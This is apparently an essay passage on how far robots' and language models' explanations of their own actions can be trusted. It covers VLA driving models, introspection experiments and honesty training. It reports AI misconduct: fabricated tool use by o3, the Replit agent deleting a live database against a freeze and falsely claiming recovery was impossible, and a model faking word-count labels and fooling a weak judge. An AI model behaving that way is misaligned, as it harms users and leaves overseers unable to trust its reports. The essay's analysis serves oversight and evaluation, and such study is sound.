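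Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images objects that the models had given as reasons, such as a stopped truck, along with their shadows and reflections. They reran three of the models on a total of 425 such cases. None of the new texts treated the missing object as present, which is good evidence that the objects in the text depended on the images. A developer worried about hallucinated perceptual events could use the same test.

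The path sometimes didn't match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated text proposing to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it generated text proposing to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Erasing an irrelevant object of similar size would be a useful control, because the editing itself might also shift the path.

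### Agreement without influence

The simplest test compares the text with what the robot did. It needs no access to the network, but it can give very different results from the editing test on the same models.

Manalu and colleagues checked which side the path ended on in every case where a model's text had included a decision to go left or right. AutoVLA's path matched the text in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. Yet changing the decision in the text had barely changed AutoVLA's path, while it had changed Alpamayo-1.5's the most relative to the camera effect.

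AutoVLA probably scores high because it also receives a driving instruction. "Turn left" could produce both a text about turning left and a path to the left, without either influencing the other. The Alpamayo models' low scores may be partly due to the measure. A car that nudges right around a truck and returns to its lane can end up on either side, depending on how the road bends. The text may also affect the car's speed more than its direction.

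*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison as a safeguard while the robot is running. The robot arm in the study sometimes wrote a correct plan to pick up the soup but then grasped the cream cheese. To prevent this, a program samples ten possible movement sequences, simulates each one, and uses GPT-4o to check from the first and last images whether the result fulfils the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes. Success on familiar tasks was 94 to 97 per cent. With a changed background and camera angle it was 45 per cent, which was still more than 17 points above the next best method.

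Wu and colleagues call this enforcing "faithfulness", but they check whether the movement fulfils the plan, not whether the plan produced the movement. Their safeguard could also help with explanations, because the selection happens in an ordinary program that can log the plan, the simulated outcomes and GPT-4o's verdicts. An explainer could then cite this log to support the claim "I used this movement because the simulation showed it picking up the soup." Why the network proposed that movement would remain unknown.

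Developers can also train a network so that its actions match its own text. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) built a model that checks five links, including whether the description fits the image and whether the path fits the stated reason. They used these checks as a reward when training a driving network. All five links held in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for a network trained only to predict the path accurately. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a network can pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. Such training could also make an unfaithful explanation harder to detect, because it removes contradictions that would have served as a warning.

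The network's answers to separate questions are no more reliable as evidence of why it acted. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which objects in a street scene affected the car. At a green light, for example, the light matters now, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could soon matter, and a parked van doesn't. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the car's path (r = −0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could still exist. But a model can evidently do well at one task without doing well at the other, since UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error and came only seventh on the questions.

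### Evidence from inside the network

If the text is unreliable, an investigator could look at the network's internal values instead. Zhang and colleagues' decision trees avoid the need to inspect those values by copying the network's behaviour, but a tree's rules may differ from how the network itself makes decisions.

#### Attention

In 2018, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues distinguished two kinds of explanation in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. An introspective explanation is tied to what the driving network used, while a rationalisation justifies the car's behaviour afterwards. Their driving network had an attention map, weights that set how much each region of the image contributed to its output. They trained a second network to describe the car's actions and give reasons for them, and encouraged it to attend to the same regions as the driving network.

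This makes it less likely that the text will mention something the driving network gave no weight. But a high weight doesn't establish a cause. An attention step calculates

$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

where α<sub>i</sub> is the weight on region *i* and *v*<sub>i</sub> is the information taken from it. The effect depends on both. Suppose a pedestrian has a weight of 0.7 but adds only 0.1 to the braking signal per unit of weight, while a red light has a weight of 0.3 and adds 2. The pedestrian then contributes 0.07 and the light 0.60. An explanation based on the attention map would name the pedestrian, although the light contributed more than eight times as much.

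Even a region that did contribute may not have changed the decision, since the car might have stopped for the light anyway. The map also doesn't show what the network responded to within a region, so attention on a pedestrian could reflect the kerb beside them. Attention maps are still useful for choosing which objects to erase in a counterfactual test, which takes less work than trying everything in view.

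#### Activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. An investigator can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect something from them, such as whether a person is in view. The investigator collects activations for images with and without people, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Running the probe on the activations from the frame just before a stop then gives something like the detector record that the robot lacks.

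A successful probe shows that the activations contained information about the person. It doesn't show that the network used that information to choose the movement, just as the logged detection didn't in the overheated-motor case. The probe may also have learned to recognise corridors instead, where people often appear, so its test images should include empty corridors and people in other places. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and it can fail even when the information is present, because the network may store it in a form the probe can't read.

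To find out whether the network used the information, an investigator has to change the activations and see whether the movement changes. One way is to replace the activations in one part of the network with those from a matching image without the person. If the robot then keeps driving, and a similar replacement from an unrelated image does not have this effect, that is good evidence that this part of the network helped cause the stop. The test can still mislead if the altered activations are unlike any the network normally produces. It also describes the cause as a layer and a set of numbers, which somebody then has to put into words.

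Storing all the activations is rarely practical. For a network with 32 layers, 4,096 values per layer and 300 input positions, at two bytes a value, one decision would take about 79 MB. Five decisions a second would take 1.4 TB an hour. Saving only the exact inputs and the network version takes much less space, and investigators can then recompute the activations for the few decisions they need to examine.

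### When a useful explanation is enough

An explanation that isn't fully faithful may still be worth having, depending on what someone wants to use it for. Foutter and colleagues similarly distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the network chose its action.

| Use | What the text has to do | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the robot's performance | Raise the success rate | Compare success with and without it |
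| Tell people what the robot will do next | Match the movement that follows | Compare the stated plan with the path |
| Let an operator correct the robot | Change the movement when edited | Edit the text and keep the images |
| Find a fault or investigate an accident | Name the actual cause | Remove the alleged cause and rerun |

I think the reply is right for the first three uses. Someone crossing the road in front of a delivery robot needs to know whether it will turn left, not whether the text caused the turn. AutoVLA's text would be fairly reliable for that purpose, but on the available evidence Alpamayo-1.5's would not. An operator who corrects a robot needs the edit to work, as it often did for Zawalski and colleagues, even if the network's own text doesn't fully account for its movements. Each use still needs testing, because text that suits one may fail at another.

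The reply fails for repairs and investigations. If the text attributes a failure to a mislabelled hammer, a developer might waste a week collecting pictures of screwdrivers when the arm had simply reached for the nearest object. After a collision, a plausible but false reason is worse than none because investigators may stop looking for the real one. In these cases, the text can suggest what to test, but developers should label it in the log as output that the network produced before the movement, not as the reason for it.

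Foutter and colleagues also argue that faithful reasoning would help robots cope with rare dangers, but their evidence is suggestive and limited. They added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes, and a language model judged whether each driving network had recognised the hazard and responded because of it. The network trained for consistency did so in about five scenes (7.6 per cent), and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in about three (4.6 per cent). In one failure, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

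## What this implies for AI systems' reports of their own errors

Alpamayo-1.5's text about yielding to a cyclist was wrong about the car's next move. Language models that work with software produce similar statements, usually after the event. When a coding agent breaks something, the programmer often asks it what happened, and it nearly always answers. Language models invent causes for the behavior of robots they observe, but this doesn't by itself show that their self-reports (statements about what they did or why they erred) are just as unreliable.

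As described earlier, a model that doesn't have the cause of a failure supplies a common one. When someone asks an agent "Why did you delete that file?", the prompt contains the conversation and perhaps the commands, but not the calculations that led to the deletion. The model will therefore probably supply a common reason here too.

An explainer that reads a robot's log has only the log to go on. A model explaining its own mistake may have more, because it runs on the same network that made the mistake, and some of what the network computed at the time might still influence what it writes. The robot results can't show whether this happens, because those explainers were describing a different system.

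The robot results show that a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the system had access to the cause of the failure. Chacón Sartori borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Lipton between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Training rewards language models for text that people find compelling, so it may favour lovely explanations over likely ones. This concern applies equally when a model explains its own errors.

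### Whether an explanation can reach the process behind it

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's explanation of its own output is not part of the process that produced the output. When someone asks a model to explain an earlier output, it generates the explanation in another run, again predicting one token after another. A true account of the mechanism would draw on the training data, the network's weights or its activations. If the model can't access these when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but it doesn't remove the problem.

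Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are external to what they explain. In one example, New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and available in legal databases. That reply came from the same source as the citations and had no better evidence behind it.

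Sarkar's argument depends on whether its "if" condition holds. While a model writes, its attention steps can use activations computed for earlier parts of the conversation, including its own previous answer. Some information about how it reached that answer could therefore be available when it writes the explanation. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses this information accurately. The argument is much stronger when the explanation comes from a new session, a different model, or a conversation from which the software has deleted the earlier reasoning, because the model is then reading a record, as any outside explainer would.

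A model's explanation of itself can be useful even if the model has no access to the process that produced its answer. Sarkar points out that people rarely explain their behaviour in terms of neurons, yet their explanations usually serve everyday purposes. A user who asks about a spreadsheet formula mostly needs to know what the formula does. Sarkar suggests that a model asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. That would help the user judge the answer, but someone investigating an error needs to know what caused it.

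### Where self-explanations fail

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added two small numbers. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the results. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the one. People usually explain addition that way in writing, so it was the probable answer.

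The model's sum was correct, but its explanation didn't match how it had calculated the sum, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation. A teacher checking the model's working would have found nothing wrong. The researchers could detect the mismatch only because they had examined the network's activations.

Other experiments introduce a known cause and check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. This resembles the experiment in which shoppers preferred the right-most stockings and praised their quality.

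Anthropic's researchers ran a related test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. They added a hint to each question, and when the hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned it well under half the time. Longer reasoning had not solved the problem, although both of the main models in that test have since been replaced.

Leaving out a hint is different from inventing a cause, and it could be innocent. A model might use the hint to pick an option, find a sound argument for it and report only the argument. But an investigator faces much the same problem either way, because the explanation gives a reason that didn't decide the answer and omits the one that did. Researchers also choose the causes in such tests, so we can't use the results to estimate how often explanations go wrong in ordinary use.

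### Evidence that models know something about themselves

To show that a model has special access to itself, researchers need to compare it with an outsider that has the same information. Nisbett and Wilson made this comparison with people, and their observers mostly did as well as the people explaining themselves. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one language model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second on the first one's behaviour to predict the same answers. The first model predicted itself better than the second did on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones, such as those with long outputs.

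*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations in a similar way. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model from a different family uses the explanation to predict how the first would behave. The researchers repeated this with an explanation written by an outside model that had given the same answer. The first model's own explanations consistently improved the predictions more, even when the outside model was stronger.

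Part of that advantage may come from the reasoning text a model writes before answering, which an outsider doesn't have. But the Gemma 3 models don't produce such text and showed an advantage too. This is decent evidence that a model's self-explanations contain something an outsider can't easily supply, but weaker evidence that they correctly identify the causes of its answers. An explanation can help someone predict a model's next answer by revealing its general habits, even if it gives the wrong reason for the last one.

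A third comparison comes closer to testing explanations against causes. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe parts of a network's processing. In one of its three tasks, models explain how removing part of the input would affect an answer, and researchers can check the explanation by removing that part. Models explained their own processing better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable.

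The same study gives three reasons for caution. Models often couldn't do this without special training, so an ordinary chatbot may lack the ability. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the trained explainer was describing an earlier version of itself. And a model explained another network better the more similar the two were. A very similar model may therefore explain a model almost as well as that model explains itself.

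*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that training on explanations raised measured faithfulness, by between 0.09 and 0.29 points for models with 13 billion parameters, depending on the style of explanation. Training the same kind of model on correct answers alone raised it by less than 0.01 in many cases and sometimes lowered it. The training explanations were one word long and the tasks were classification, which is very different from explaining why an agent ran a command.

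#### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested models' access to their own internal states more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed anything. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested only Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1.

The first step was to find a pattern of activations that represents a word such as "dust". Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding the resulting pattern while the model handled a different prompt "injected" the concept:

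$$v_w = h(w) - \bar{h}, \qquad h' = h + s\,v_w$$

Here *h*(*w*) is the activation pattern for the word, $\bar{h}$ is the average for other words, and *s* is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word and also identified the concept. A later report could have been based on the model's own output, such as repeated mentions of dust. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, none of the production models reported an injected thought in 100 trials.

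Lindsey also checked whether the injections just made the model more likely to answer "yes". They didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The model might also have claimed to detect something because doing so gave it a way to write about the word. But when the prompt let it choose any topic if it had detected nothing, the rate stayed about the same, at 18 per cent of 50 trials.

At these rates, the absence of a report is much less informative than a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, uses a prompt stating that half the trials contain an injection. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. If the same rates applied to the follow-up, a successful report would make an injection at least 87 per cent likely. Without a report, an injection would still be about 44 per cent likely, barely below the initial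 50 per cent. In one trial where the injected word was "ocean", the model produced a denial that it had detected anything, followed by the statement that "the ocean remains calm".

The results also depend on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had identified the concept. Someone who asks an agent about a mistake usually asks an open question like this, without telling it what kind of internal event to look for.

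Even when the model correctly reported an injected thought, it added details that the experiment could not verify. It described the thoughts as "overly intense", or compared them to a light in a dark room. Lindsey warns that such details may be made up. A model can therefore detect something real and still invent part of its description, much like the mixed answer in the coffee errand.

#### Owning up to a word it didn't write

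Another of Lindsey's experiments involves something closer to a report of an error. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation, as though the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if the researchers also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional.

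This suggests that the model drew on its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word, and didn't just read the transcript. That is good evidence against the claim that self-explanations can never draw on the process behind an output. But a report that draws on that process can still be false, since the model took responsibility for a word that someone else had inserted. The coat-stand report was false in a similar way.

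Lindsey describes the abilities as "highly unreliable" and stresses that injection is unlike anything in a model's normal use. The mechanisms could also be narrow, so a model that can sometimes detect an unusual concept may still be unable to report why it chose one command over another, and nobody has shown that it can.

### What software agents report after a failure

Software agents usually leave a record of their commands, so many of their claims are easy to check. In 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code, in one case on a laptop, although it had no tool for running code. When challenged, it often defended the claim by inventing more details. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 also fabricated a report of search results that the user couldn't verify. Such claims can be exposed by checking whether the list of tool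 calls contains the action, without any theory of introspection.

In a better-known case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent then admitted running unauthorised commands and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval. Some of the agent's claims were much easier to check than others.

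| The agent's claim | What would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live data | The database and its command history | Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
| It had ignored instructions | The conversation | Lemkin's account agrees |
| Rollback was impossible | The documentation, or an attempt | False |
| It had destroyed every version of the database | The backups | False |
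| It had "panicked" at empty query results | The log could show empty results but not panic | Unknown |

The claims about rollback mattered most because Lemkin might have given up on the data if he had believed them. In an 18 July post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback had worked. Nolan describes the recovery as manual, which is hard to reconcile with that post. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to The Stack.

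SaaStr's own account calls the agent's claim that the deletion was permanent a "lie", but also offers a more ordinary explanation. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. Deleting a database without a backup often is permanent, so a model without that documentation would probably make the same claim. Replit's public quick-start guide did describe a rollback that included database changes. Replit later gave the agent access to its documentation, a sensible fix for this kind of error, just as logging the charger would be for a robot.

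The claim about panic lasted longer. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing that it "panicked instead of thinking". SaaStr then listed among the causes that the agent "panicked" after seeing empty results and ran destructive commands. An explanation that nobody could check had become part of the account of what went wrong. The same list includes a cause that engineers could verify and fix, the agent's direct access to the live database. Replit responded by separating the development and live databases.

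People often believe admissions of guilt because an innocent person has little reason to make one. That reasoning doesn't apply well to an AI agent, which faces no comparable penalty and may just be agreeing with an angry user. The Replit agent's admissions were partly true, but it also exaggerated the damage, so anyone who believed the whole confession because it was unflattering would have wrongly concluded that the data was gone.

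The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so we can't tell whether the agent mentioned panic unprompted or in response to a question that suggested it.

### Training models to confess

A model may give a false report because it lacks the relevant information, or because its training rewarded something other than honesty. Honesty training can help only with the second problem. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic compares honesty techniques and describes the ideal one as making a model truthful to the best of its knowledge. The most effective in its tests were prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception. Neither would have given Replit's agent the information that a rollback was possible.

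OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for getting models to report their own misconduct. After a model answers, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model doesn't lose reward by admitting that it cheated.

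In OpenAI's example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model added a count in brackets after each sentence, which made the letter appear to comply. In the published version, the first sentence has 11 words and the third has 20, but both are labeled 12. In its confession, the model admitted that the answer had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. Averaged across the tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. As worded, this is a share of all runs, not of the runs with a violation. The proportion of violations that went unconfessed is then

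$$\text{missed} = \frac{0.044}{\text{share of runs with a violation}}$$

If the model broke instructions in half the runs, it failed to confess in about 9 per cent of those cases. If it broke them in a fifth of the runs, it failed to confess in 22 per cent of cases. The tests were designed to cause violations, so 9 per cent is probably closer to the truth, but 4.4 per cent still understates the chance that a violation goes unreported.

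The researchers also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. During training, the weak judge's scores for its main answers rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period, even though an equally weak judge was scoring them. OpenAI explains this by arguing that telling the truth is usually easier than making up a false account that will pass inspection.

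That may stop being true when a judge can't check the account. A judge can check a confession to a wrong word count by counting the words, but checking a report that a long piece of research contains no shortcuts could be as hard as checking the research itself. A model that was good at predicting which violations the judge would miss could earn full reward by confessing only to the others. OpenAI presents the work as a small-scale proof of concept, and its results don't show what would happen with more capable models.

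Most of the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. The empty grasp in the mug example would be a similar case for a robot. A log can supply information that the system never had, which confession training can't do.

Confessions also state only whether the model followed its instructions, which someone can often verify from the output. Most investigators want to know why it failed to. OpenAI leaves that explanation to the chain of thought, which has the problems that the hint experiments revealed.

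### When to believe a self-report

The evidence supports treating an agent's claims about what it did differently from its claims about what is possible. The log should replace the agent's account of what it did, since reading the list of commands takes little effort and the agent may have invented an entry. Claims about what is possible, such as whether a deletion can be undone, need a check against documentation, or a safe attempt, before anyone acts on them. Asking the same model again isn't a check, because the model can repeat the error, as ChatGPT did when one of the New York lawyers asked it whether a case it had invented was real.

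Claims about causes are harder to check, but developers can test some of them. If an agent attributes a deletion to empty query results, a developer can restore the earlier state in a copy of the system, supply normal results and see over several runs whether the agent still deletes the data. This would show whether empty results made the deletion more likely, but not that the agent had panicked. Claims about feelings, motives or methods of calculation should stay out of an incident report's findings unless someone with access to the model's activations has tested them. Investigators can still use these claims to decide what to examine.

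Nobody can check every report, so a developer needs to know how much to believe the unchecked ones. The natural measure is how often an agent's reports agree with the log, but a single figure can mislead, as it did for the judge that called nearly every run a failure.

Two rates are more useful: the share of its real errors that the agent admits, *a*, and the share of successful tasks for which it wrongly reports an error, *b*. If a fraction *e* of tasks contain an error, then after a report of success

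$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{reported success}) = \frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a) + (1-e)(1-b)}$$

The table's figures are based on the assumptions that 10 per cent of tasks contain an error and that the agent wrongly reports an error in 2 per cent of successful tasks.

| Share of errors the agent admits | Chance of an error after "success" | Chance of an error after "error" |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | 82% |
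| 18% | 8.5% | 50% |

The second row uses the rate implied by Claude Code's false claims of success in the robot-coding tests described earlier. A report of success from such an agent lowers the chance of an error only from 10 to 8.5 per cent, so the developer should inspect the result almost as often as without a report. With the more candid agent, the developer could reasonably check a small random sample of reported successes and most reported errors.

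The sample has to be random, because an agent may be accurate about routine tasks and wrong about unusual ones. The rates apply only to the kind of claim the developer checked. If an agent's reports of its commands match the log 300 times out of 300, that record is a good reason to trust its reports of commands, but little reason to believe its explanations of why it ran them. The developer should measure the rates again after any change to the model, its instructions or how much of its own history it can read.
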